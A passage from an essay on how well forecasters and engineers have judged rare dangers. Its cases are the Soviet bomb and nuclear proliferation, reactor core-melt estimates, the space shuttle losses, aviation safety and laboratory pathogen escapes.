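One reason the forecasts drifted was that few forecasters said exactly what they were predicting. A country could be said to have the bomb when it understood the design, ran a reactor, tested a device or could destroy an American city, and these events might be years apart. Many well-informed people gave the same number, so they seemed to agree, although they had reached it by different and sometimes contradictory arguments. Any forecast given as a number of years from now can drift in this way, including guesses about how long a lead in AI will last.

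### What spying and secrecy changed

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford when he wrote his study, cites an estimate that Soviet spies obtained 10,000 typed pages of material in all. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a British official, sent Moscow a summary of Britain's secret study of the bomb, at about the time American scientists saw it. In 1943 spies reported that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would produce plutonium, which could be used in a bomb. Soviet physicists had thought that reactors needed enriched uranium and had not considered plutonium. In October 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos with the British team, passed on a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

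Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviets one to two years, though Ord cautions that nobody can know for sure. By that estimate, without spying they would have tested a bomb between August 1950 and August 1951. The forecasts by Szilard, Bethe and Seitz would then have been about right, as would British intelligence's 1948 forecast of a bomb by January 1951. The CIA's most probable date would still have been two or three years too late, so spying accounts for a quarter to a half of the agency's error.

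The forecasters did not allow for Soviet spying. Groves knew more than anyone about the spying on his project, but he seems not to have taken it into account. Steury notes that CIA analysts still believed in July 1950 that the Soviets had gained nothing from spying. A British court had convicted Fuchs four months earlier.

Secrecy sometimes gave information away. Ord describes how the Soviets realised in 1940 that the Americans must be working on a bomb, because prominent physicists' names had begun to disappear from scientific journals. In August 1945 the American government published an official account of the project, the Smyth Report, without its most sensitive details. The first version accidentally included a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which by-products build up and can shut a reactor down. Officials removed the sentence from the second version, and Soviet readers who compared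 the two sentence by sentence realised that reactor poisoning must be important.

The most valuable secret may have been that a bomb could be built. Before August 1945, a government that paid for a full programme risked spending a fortune on a weapon that might not work. The bombing of Hiroshima removed that doubt, and the Soviet government immediately expanded its programme.

The uranium monopoly worked better than secrecy did. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet programme, said that uranium captured in Germany had brought forward its first plutonium reactor by about a year, which suggests the Soviets badly needed ore. But low-grade ore is common, and as Ord points out, nobody could have controlled it all for long. Groves was right that hoarding uranium could slow the Soviets down, but wrong about how long it would delay them.

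### Kennedy's fear of 25 nuclear powers

After 1949, experts overcorrected and expected the bomb to spread more widely than it did. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted making atomic weapons once it was physically able to. In the magazine Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, who manages grants on nuclear risk, cites a survey of forecasts from 1949 to 1964. An overwhelming majority of the classified and academic studies in it implied that the bomb would inevitably spread to more states.

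John F. Kennedy made such forecasts more than once. During the 1960 election campaign, he said there were indications that 10, 15 or 20 nations, including China, would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003). China tested its first bomb in October 1964, but it was only the fifth country to do so.

Kennedy gave his best-known warning at a press conference on 21 March 1963. *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) quotes him as "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He added that he could see the possibility of 15, 20 or 25 in the 1970s. He offered the 25 only as a possibility, though people often cite it as his prediction. The full version of the first remark, in Time's *Week of Mar. 29, 1963*, includes the condition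 "unless we are successful".

There were six nuclear powers in 1970, counting Israel, which had secretly built a bomb in 1967. India's test in 1974 made seven. Kennedy had feared that 11 to 16 more countries would get the bomb between 1963 and 1975, and three did.

A month before the press conference, Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had sent him a secret study that was more cautious. It listed eight states that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. Two of them, China and Israel, had done so by then. India followed in 1974 and South Africa some years later, although South Africa then dismantled its six weapons. The other four never built one.

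Later forecasters were swayed by the most recent event. The CIA expected only one new nuclear state between 1966 and 1976, but there were two. After India's nuclear test, CIA analysts listed ten more countries with the potential and incentives to follow. Only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa have done so since.

*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks armaments, counts nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. They had about 12,187 warheads between them in January 2026. The number of states could still grow, since the paper also reports that some world leaders now recommend nuclear weapons as a guarantee against attack. But any increase would come long after the date in Kennedy's forecast.

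### Why so few countries built the bomb

Alliances explain several of McNamara's wrong forecasts. The United States promised to defend West Germany, Japan and Australia, which gave them less reason to build their own nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union suppressed its allies' nuclear ambitions. But Sweden gave up its programme without belonging to an alliance.

Robichaud compares the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 in its early years to a white picket fence. France and China stayed out at first, as did Israel, India, Pakistan and South Africa, all four of which built weapons. The treaty cannot have held back countries that had already lost interest in the bomb, though it gave them a way to reassure their neighbours. It mattered more after India's test, when exporters of nuclear equipment agreed on common restrictions and many more countries joined the treaty.

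The cost of a bomb probably discouraged governments that only half wanted one, but it did not stop determined ones such as Pakistan and North Korea, which are not rich. McNamara expected costs to fall by a factor of two to five, and thought that many more countries might then build bombs. Sanctions likewise may have deterred some governments from trying, but they failed to stop North Korea. Some outside pressure was military, as when Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

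Luck also helped limit the number of nuclear states. International inspectors discovered Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme only after Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the 1991 war that followed. If Iraq had delayed the invasion, there might now be ten nuclear states instead of nine.

None of these explanations covers every country, and nobody can test what would have happened if one of these factors had been absent. Robichaud gives most weight to the governments' own choices. He argues that the vast majority weighed the costs and benefits and decided against the bomb, and that the other pressures influenced their decisions. His account fits the Swedish case better than one based on the treaty or on alliances alone.

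Kennedy's warning may also have helped prevent the spread it predicted. He wanted to persuade people to act, and by 1965 the Americans and Soviets were negotiating over a treaty. His forecast is hard to score because it was conditional and the condition was partly met. Still, he was probably too pessimistic even about a world without the treaty, since he was counting countries that could build a bomb, and many of them did not much want one.

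### Which way the errors ran, and how large they were

In July 1948 the CIA judged that the first Soviet atomic test would most probably come in five years. It came in 14 months, so the agency overestimated the wait by a factor of about four. Kennedy's forecast of 11 to 16 new nuclear powers by 1975 was four to five times too high. The errors were similar in size but opposite in direction. Someone who concluded from the 1949 test that weapons always spread faster than experts expect, and raised later forecasts accordingly, would have made the second error worse.

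In both periods forecasters focused mainly on whether a country could build a bomb and gave too little thought to how much its government wanted one. They doubted that Soviet industry could do it and underestimated Stalin's determination. Later they recognized that Sweden and Japan were capable of building a bomb but overestimated how much they wanted to.

Forecasters also relied on their opinion of a country's scientists instead of evidence. Germany never came close to building a bomb, but in 1942 American scientists, who admired their German colleagues, believed it was between six months and two years ahead in the race. The Germans were no better at judging their rivals. In July 1943 an official assured Hermann Göring, one of the most powerful men in the Nazi government, that the Americans "cannot have a surprise in store for us."

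American intelligence did get two of these questions right. In 1944 investigators following the Allied armies found papers German scientists had left behind, and correctly concluded that Germany would not have a bomb before the war ended. In 1964, after satellites had photographed the test site, the American government announced that China was about to test a bomb, which it did a few weeks later. In both cases the analysts had direct evidence of the programme's progress and did not need to guess from the country's industry or ore stocks.

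## Calculated odds of disaster compared with accidents that happened

Unlike the CIA's analysts, who had to guess at work they could not see, engineers who vouch for a reactor or a spacecraft know their machine well. They often state the chance of a disaster as a number. People can rarely check such numbers, but the world's nuclear power reactors have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), and the space shuttle flew 135 times. That is enough experience to compare the calculated odds with the accidents in both cases.

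### How engineers calculate the odds

Engineers calculate the chance of an accident nobody has seen from smaller, common failures. They start with a fault, such as a broken cooling pipe, and ask whether each safety system would then work. The answers form an event tree, in which every path ends in either a safe shutdown or an accident. To find the chance that one safety system fails, they draw a fault tree, which traces the failure back to the pump failures, valve failures and human mistakes that could cause it. They have records of how often these happen.

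They then multiply the probabilities along each path and add up the paths that end in an accident. Suppose a certain pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the emergency pumps fail 1 time in 100, and the backup pumps also fail 1 time in 100. The chance of all three in a given year is 1 in 10 million. If the reactor had 500 accident paths with the same odds, the total would be 1 in 20,000 a year.

The multiplication works only if the failures are independent. Suppose that once in 100,000 years a flood breaks the pipe and disables both sets of pumps. That flood is a hundred times as likely as the sequence of failures whose odds the engineers calculated. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and adding more pumps in the same basement would not prevent it.

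The physicist Suvrat Raju notes in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (2014) that the Fukushima nuclear complex in Japan had 13 backup diesel generators. If each had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of exactly 12 failing in the same year would be about 1 in 100 billion. In March 2011 a tsunami disabled 12 of them at once.

### The Reactor Safety Study

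Early estimates of reactor safety were little more than opinion. In 1957, the US Atomic Energy Commission relied on a poll of experts to put the chance of a catastrophic accident at around one in a million per reactor-year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The Commission admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would. Raju cites a 1966 assessment in which General Electric also arrived at one in a million, by multiplying the failure rates of three major subsystems that were each expected to fail only once in a hundred years.

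The commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and some of its officials wanted to prove to the public that reactors were safe. In 1972 it asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), to direct a proper calculation of the risk. The work took 60 people three years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the older commission's regulatory work in January 1975, published the results that year as the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400). Rasmussen's team estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. With 100 reactors running, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt somewhere in the United States each year.

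The team gave its accident probabilities an uncertainty of about a factor of five in either direction, which would put the odds of a core melt between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 100,000. It conceded that nobody could prove its list of accidents complete, but thought it was unlikely to have missed one big enough to matter.

By the time the final version appeared, a fire had cast doubt on this. In March 1975, human error started a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The builders had broken the rules by running cables for supposedly separate safety systems too close together, so the fire disabled several of those systems at once. After five and a half hours, the operators had lost control of all 11 valves that kept the pressure low, and the only pump still feeding water to the reactor was not intended for the job. They repaired the valves in time. Rasmussen's study did not include fire among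 the important causes of accidents.

In 1977 the regulators asked a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method but criticised how Rasmussen's team had used it. They concluded that the study's error bounds were "greatly understated", though they could not say by how much.

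They also could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. The team had handled common causes poorly, which would make the figure too low. But the team had also often chosen cautious values for uncertain quantities and made little allowance for operators who improvise, as the staff at Browns Ferry did, and both would make the figure too high. The utilities' research institute replied in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the estimate was probably quite pessimistic, and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four.

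In their review, Lewis and colleagues criticized the Rasmussen team's estimate of the chance that the last four pressure valves at Browns Ferry would have failed earlier, when the reactor needed more water. The team treated the failure as random and got 63%. But the four valves drew on one tank of compressed air, which ran out from repeated use. By the same reasoning, the reviewers wrote, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank has a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next one.

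On 18 January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it did not regard the overall risk estimate as reliable, though it continued to support the method. Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A small leak of coolant and mistakes by the operators caused the accident, and Rasmussen's team had identified both as major contributors to the risk. In the agency's short history *The Reactor Safety Study*, its historian Thomas Wellock credits the accident with saving the method. Investigators called for more use of it, and engineers began to use it to find weak points in reactors rather than to prove to the public that reactors were safe.

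The study was therefore more useful for ranking dangers than for estimating the total risk. An engineer who leaves out some paths to an accident can still rank the others correctly, but the total will be too low.

### How many cores have melted

Several people have since counted core melts around the world. They get different rates because they disagree about which accidents and reactors to include.

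| Count | Accidents | Reactor-years | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raju, commercial reactors, to 2012, each reactor counted | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,906 |
| Raju, the same, Fukushima counted once | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,541 |
| Raju, only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, each counted once | 3 | 15,247 | 1 in 5,082 |

Rose and Sweeting (2016) calculated a rate of 1 in 3,704 reactor-years. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* gives 10 events in more than 19,000 reactor-years to the end of 2021, or about 1 in 1,900. This rate matches Raju's first figure by coincidence, since Visualizing Energy counts Fukushima once and includes experimental reactors.

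Whether the three reactor meltdowns at Fukushima count as three accidents or one makes a real difference. Raju prefers three, because each reactor contributed its own years of operation to the total. That is the right way to calculate how often reactors are lost. But counting one is safer when testing a calculation that treats accidents as independent, because a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns.

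At the study's estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the world should have had 0.76 core melts by the end of 2012. The chance of six or more would have been about 1 in 7,000, so the estimate is clearly too low for the world's reactors as a whole. The rates that count every kind of core melt are five to ten times higher than the estimate, and all fall outside the factor-of-five margin of error that Rasmussen's team allowed.

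But the team studied only the two water-cooled reactor types used in American power stations. It never claimed to describe the world's reactors as a whole, and critics object to lumping them together. Chernobyl and the two French reactors on Raju's list were of other designs, which used graphite to sustain the chain reaction. Leaving them out reduces the six events to three. By the study's estimate, the chance of three or more would be about 4% even if all the world's reactor-years had come from the American types. The United States itself has had one core melt at a commercial plant in more than 4,000 reactor-years. If the study was right, the chance of at least one was nearly 20%, so the American record alone cannot refute it. However, the reactors that melted at Fukushima were an American design of a type the team had studied.

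The pooled figures also mix old practices with new ones. Visualizing Energy points out that many of the accidents happened in the industry's early years or at research reactors, and cites estimates from the early 2000s of one core-damage accident in 20,000 to 50,000 reactor-years. Those estimates come from the same kind of calculation, so they can't be used to check its reliability. Evidence from actual accidents on whether safety has improved is mixed. Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* reports that accidents of all sizes became much less frequent after Chernobyl and then stayed at about the same rate. Rose and Sweeting found little or no learning from past accidents, depending on which database they used.

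Manufacturers have since calculated far lower odds for newer designs. Westinghouse puts the odds of a core melt in its AP1000 at about 1 in 2 million per reactor-year. Raju argues that the accident record rules out figures this low, even if safety has improved steadily. Strictly, the record cannot refute a claim about a new reactor, because it comes from older ones. Operating experience could not practically confirm the claim either, because showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 2 million would take about 6 million reactor-years without a core melt. The world's 450 or so reactors would need about 13,000 years to accumulate them.

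### The space shuttle

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report by the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

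The shuttle used two solid-fuel boosters. The official in charge of launch safety had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rockets had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design and believed that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, and that because the shuttle did, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

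Hot gas leaking through a joint in one of the boosters had destroyed Challenger. The rubber rings that sealed the joints had eroded on earlier flights, although their designers had never intended them to. On one flight the gas had eroded a ring a third of the way to the depth at which rings failed in tests, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman compared the erosion to a crack a third of the way through a bridge beam under its normal load. Such a bridge has no safety factor, because its designers did not expect any cracks.

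Managers also took each safe return as a reason to accept the same risk on the next flight. Shuttles had flown 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger's last launch. That record alone supports, with 95% confidence, only the conclusion that the rate of loss was below about 1 in 8. The eroded rings were additional evidence, which pointed to danger.

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, and retired the fleet in 2011 after 2 losses in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The chance of losing two or more would have been just under one in a million if the managers' figure had been right, and about 39% if the engineers' 1 in 100 had been right. The record fits the engineers' estimate far better, but engineers also disagreed with each other. For the main engines alone, the manufacturer's engineers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, while NASA's own engineers estimated 1 in 300.

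A piece of insulating foam from the external fuel tank broke a hole in Columbia's wing, which led to the loss of the shuttle. Foam had come off on earlier flights, and managers had grown used to it. In 1986, Feynman had asked whether the weaknesses behind the booster failure existed throughout the organisation, and had found similar ones in the handling of the main engines. Nobody on the commission studied the external tank in the same way.

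### When the calculation itself is wrong

A calculated probability assumes that the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the chance that it is not. Let X be the accident and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

P(X|A) is the probability of the accident if the argument is sound, which is the number in the engineers' report. P(X|not A) is the probability of the accident if the argument has a flaw.

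Suppose engineers calculate a risk of 1 in 20,000 a year, but there is a 10% chance that their argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then (0.9 × 0.00005) + (0.1 × 0.001) = 0.000145 a year, or about 1 in 6,900. More than two-thirds of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

Extra effort may therefore be better spent checking the safety argument than adding safety systems. If the engineers added safety systems until the calculated risk was one in a million, the overall risk would fall only to about 1 in 9,900. If they instead had the argument checked until the chance of a flaw was 1%, the overall risk would fall to about 1 in 16,800, with no change to the machine.

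The smaller the calculated risk, the more the chance of a flaw in the calculation matters. Ord and colleagues consider a report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000 and the risk given a flaw is also 1 in 1,000, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times higher. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes an extreme case. Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that destroyed the Earth. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 1 in 10⁴⁰, but nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake.

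Errors in scientific work are common enough to affect how far calculated odds of disaster can be trusted. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal's papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the leading journals. Journals retract papers only for serious flaws that someone notices. In two leading journals, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, and hospitals get the dose of a drug wrong 1 to 2% of the time. In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because one program used imperial units and another expected metric.

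Their paper separates three ways an argument can fail. The theory may be inadequate, the model may leave out something important, or the arithmetic may be wrong. The reactor study's main weakness was in its model, which left out fires as a serious threat, so checking the arithmetic would not have revealed the problem.

If a risk is calculated at 30%, uncertainty about the calculation could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher. But a risk calculated at one in a billion has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. Any argument for safety could be flawed, but Ord and colleagues reply that more evidence can still help, because two independent arguments are less likely to both be wrong than one is alone. Defenders of the collider had a second argument, which was that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and other bodies at higher energies for billions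 of years without destroying them.

The formula's weak point is that nobody can calculate P(X|not A). In the example above, changing it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 raises the overall risk from 1 in 6,900 to about 1 in 960. The formula therefore cannot give the true risk, but even with a rough guess for P(X|not A), it can show when the calculated figure deserves little weight.

### Whether complex systems have to fail

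The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that no safety argument could be good enough for some technologies. *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on Three Mile Island, classifies systems by two features. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one failure quickly leads to the next, with little time or slack to stop it. Perrow argued that systems with both features will eventually have a serious accident, however careful their operators are. He called such accidents "normal" because the system's structure makes them inevitable, even if they are rare.

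At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape. A light in the control room went out when the system signaled the valve to close, and operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. They thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. In Perrow's view, adding a safety device does not necessarily solve the problem, because it also adds a part that can interact with the others.

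A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied apparent exceptions to this. US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station all did dangerous work for long periods with very few disasters. In these high-reliability organisations, leaders put safety ahead of output, people checked one another's work, and crews trained constantly. On a carrier's deck, even a junior sailor could stop a landing. However, the researchers had chosen organisations with good records, so they could not tell whether others with the same habits had failed.

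Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested both theories on US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). No American weapon had ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion or started a war, which seemed to favour the optimists, but Sagan found many near misses in the archives. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead set off the alarm for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

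In another case, a backup for the early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, created a new danger. The air force kept a bomber flying near the base so that the crew could report whether it still existed if contact failed. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the radar station, commanders would have lost contact with both at once, just as they would have in a Soviet attack.

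Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained this history better. He also found that the military often failed to learn from its mistakes, because officers had reasons to hide them or to blame individuals. But the near misses do not settle which theory is right, since people did stop the fighters, and the bombs at Thule did not produce a nuclear explosion. Perrow gave no rate for the accidents he called inevitable, so a long run of safety can never prove him wrong. The Berkeley researchers' theory is also hard to disprove, since its defenders can always say after an accident that the organisation was not a high-reliability one. Sagan's evidence is most useful for showing that the absence of a catastrophe does not prove a large margin of safety.

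### Why flying became so much safer

Commercial aviation is complicated and fast and leaves little room for error, but it has become far safer, so people who doubted in 1970 that airlines could control the dangers of flying would have been wrong. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that one airline passenger died for every 350,000 who boarded a flight worldwide from 1968 to 1977. From 2018 to 2022, one died for every 13.7 million, a risk about 39 times lower.

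Airlines gain experience much faster than reactor operators. They make more than 30 million flights a year, so a fault that causes trouble once in a million flights will do so dozens of times a year. If one core melt occurred every 20,000 reactor-years, the world's reactors would have one about every 44 years. Aviation engineers can therefore compare their calculations with results and correct them within a career.

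The aviation industry also learned from experience. Crash recorders survive most accidents, and investigators in many countries publish what they find. Since 1976, American pilots and controllers have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, so the industry also learns from errors that hurt nobody. Manufacturers fitted devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground or another aircraft. After the collision at Tenerife, airlines began training junior crew to challenge their captains. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft well apart, which gives people time to deal with a problem before it spreads.

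Even so, a calculation can fail in aviation. Regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault is supposed to cause one. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Boeing's engineers had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and respond. In October 2018 a MAX crashed off Indonesia. Analysts at the US aviation regulator then estimated that, without a fix, there could be as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The regulator warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Less than five months after the first crash, another MAX crashed in Ethiopia. The two crashes killed 346 people.

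## Escapes from laboratories and leaks of secret software

People who work with dangerous microbes trust a series of barriers to contain them, and investigators have reconstructed how some of those barriers failed. Spy agencies trust secrecy to protect the software they collect for breaking into computers, but some of it leaked in 2017, with consequences in about 150 countries.

### What each barrier is for

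ASPR's *Biosafety Levels*, a guide from the US health department, describes the four levels into which governments commonly sort laboratories. At level 1, staff handle microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill, and can work at an open bench. Level 2 is for germs that can infect someone who swallows them or gets them in a cut, so it adds handwashing sinks, self-closing doors and equipment for sterilising waste. Level 3 is for germs that travel through the air and can kill. Staff handle them in cabinets whose airflow keeps the germs away from their faces, and fans draw air in from the corridor so that laboratory air does not drift out. Level 4 is for life-threatening germs with no vaccine or treatment. Staff either wear suits with their own air supply and shower before leaving, or reach into sealed cabinets.

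The cabinets and gloves protect the worker, while the airflow, filters and drains protect everyone else. Two further barriers depend on people. Staff have to kill, or "inactivate", a germ before taking a sample to a less secure room, and workers who feel ill have to tell someone.

### Five escapes

Janet Parker, the photographer who died of smallpox in Birmingham in 1978, worked one floor above the laboratory of Henry Bedson, a respected virologist. Shooter (1980), in *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox*, found that official inspectors had visited the laboratory twice and both times recommended that the work continue, although the facilities fell far short of the required standard. According to Medical Independent's *On the results of laboratory accidents* (2021), the laboratory had none of the airlocks, air filters and showers that the government's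 advisers demanded for smallpox, and Bedson was one of those advisers. The World Health Organization (WHO) was less confident, and in 1977 it refused to make the laboratory one of its official smallpox centres. Bedson told the WHO that his smallpox work was declining, but he was rushing to finish it.

Shooter thought the virus had probably drifted up a service duct. But in 1979 a court acquitted the university of breaking safety law, after experts testified that this route was very unlikely. Nobody has established how Parker caught the disease. Her mother had a mild case and recovered. Bedson took his own life while in quarantine. In 1966 another photographer at the same medical school caught a mild form of smallpox, and at least 12 more people in the region fell ill, but there is no record of a formal inquiry.

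In April 1979, anthrax spores leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, a review of seven such events, cites a former Soviet weapons scientist's account that workers removed a clogged exhaust filter, nobody replaced it, and the machines ran for several hours. At least 66 people died, and most of the victims had lived or worked within 4 km of the plant. Workers had complained about clogged filters and neglected maintenance before the accident.

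The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. It could not admit the accident without admitting that it had violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the plant's work. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, judged the meat story plausible after a visit to Moscow in 1986. In 1992 he took a team to the city and mapped where the victims had been during working hours. They had all been directly downwind of the plant.

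SARS, a severe lung disease, killed nearly 800 people before the WHO declared the epidemic contained in July 2003. Laboratory workers then caught it in three places within nine months. In Singapore, a student thought he was handling only West Nile virus, but the samples were contaminated with SARS. In Taiwan, a scientist at a level 4 laboratory was hurrying to catch a flight and cleaned up a leaking waste bag without proper protection. Neither infected anyone else. In Beijing, staff treated the virus with a chemical that was supposed to kill it, then handled it outside the secure laboratory without verifying that the treatment had worked. Eleven people fell ill there in 2004, and one of them, the mother of an infected student, died. Officials quarantined 747 people.

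In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease appeared on a farm near Pirbright in southern England. Two facilities there, a government-funded institute and a vaccine factory, were the only places in the country allowed to hold the virus. The outbreak strain, from 1967, no longer circulated anywhere, but both facilities used it. It had leaked from a damaged pipe carrying partly treated waste, and vehicles had probably carried contaminated mud to the farms. People at the site had long known the pipes were in poor condition. Farmers had to slaughter 1,578 animals, and the losses came to about £200 million. Officials relaxed restrictions too early, believing the outbreak was over, and the disease returned in September.

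In October 1995 a virus that kills rabbits, which are serious pests in Australia, escaped from a trial on Wardang Island, several kilometres off the country's southern coast. Australian scientists were testing it there in fenced pens, and they trusted the fences and the sea to contain it while the government considered whether to use it. Flies probably carried it to the mainland, where by a common estimate it killed about 10 million rabbits in two months. Some people had feared that it would spread to other animals, but the scientists were right that it was safe for other species, and the government approved it the following year. In 1997 New Zealand farmers smuggled the virus into their country after their own government had refused permission.

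At Birmingham, Sverdlovsk and Pirbright, somebody had noticed a weakness before the escape. But investigators look for such warnings only after something has gone wrong, so these cases don't show that warnings are a reliable sign of trouble. Many laboratories with worn pipes and worried staff have probably never had an escape, and nobody has written reports about them.

### Why the totals give no rate

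Researchers have tried several times to count such events.

Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, searched journals, databases and media reports. Zavaleta-Monestel, Rojas-Chinchilla and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking the Threat, 50 Years of Laboratory-Acquired Infections*, covered a longer period and applied stricter rules about sources. The largest and newest count is by Dhawan, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of fatalities and secondary transmission in laboratory pathogen incidents, 1900-2025*.

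| Count | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Blacksell and colleagues | 2000 to 2021 | 309 infections of laboratory workers and students, 8 of them fatal, and 16 escapes |
| Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues | 1974 to 2024 | about 11,900 infections in about 430 incidents |
| *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* | 1901 to 2024 | 70 leaks, 29 of them fatal |
| Dhawan and colleagues | 1900 to 2025 | 1,126 incidents, 81 of them fatal and 148 with five or more cases |

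The totals differ mostly because the researchers counted different things, and a single event can dominate them. In 2019 a factory in Lanzhou, China, that made a vaccine against brucellosis, an animal disease that people can catch, used expired disinfectant. Live bacteria escaped in its waste gas and infected 10,528 people. Blacksell and colleagues list that leak as one of their 16 escapes. It makes up about 88% of the infections in Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues' count, so China has 89% of the infections in that count but 4% of the incidents. The United States has 4% of the infections and 37.5% of the incidents.

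The death toll depends even more on one event. A manuscript of the review of seven outbreaks attributes 702,267 deaths to its 70 leaks, nearly all from an influenza strain that appeared in China and the Soviet Union in 1977. The strain was so similar to those from about 1950 that it had probably been kept frozen since then. The review treats a laboratory release as established, while Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues call it a hypothesis and point to a vaccine trial. Without the influenza, the toll would be a few thousand at most. The WHO's scientific advisers think that natural spread from animals is the best-supported explanation for Covid-19 but cannot exclude a laboratory accident. If there was one, it killed far more people than all other escapes combined.

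These totals can't be turned into rates without a denominator, such as the number of people working with dangerous germs or the hours they spend on it. Sixteen escapes in 22 years would be alarming if the world had 50 such laboratories and much less so if it had 5,000, and nobody knows how many there are. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* gives some rare figures for the United States, which had 1,362 level 3 laboratories in 2008. In 2010, 10,639 American workers had official approval to handle the most dangerous germs and toxins. From 2004 to 2010, laboratories reported 639 releases to the government, 11 of which infected a worker. None of the 11 workers died or infected anyone else.

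If the number of approved workers was about the same in all seven years, their work totaled roughly 74,500 worker-years, or one reported infection for every 6,800 worker-years. This is a respectable record, though approved workers may have spent little time with the germs. It is weak evidence about outbreaks, because when none of 11 infected people passes on a disease, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance of passing it on is below about 24%. The record also covers many different germs, some of which barely spread between people.

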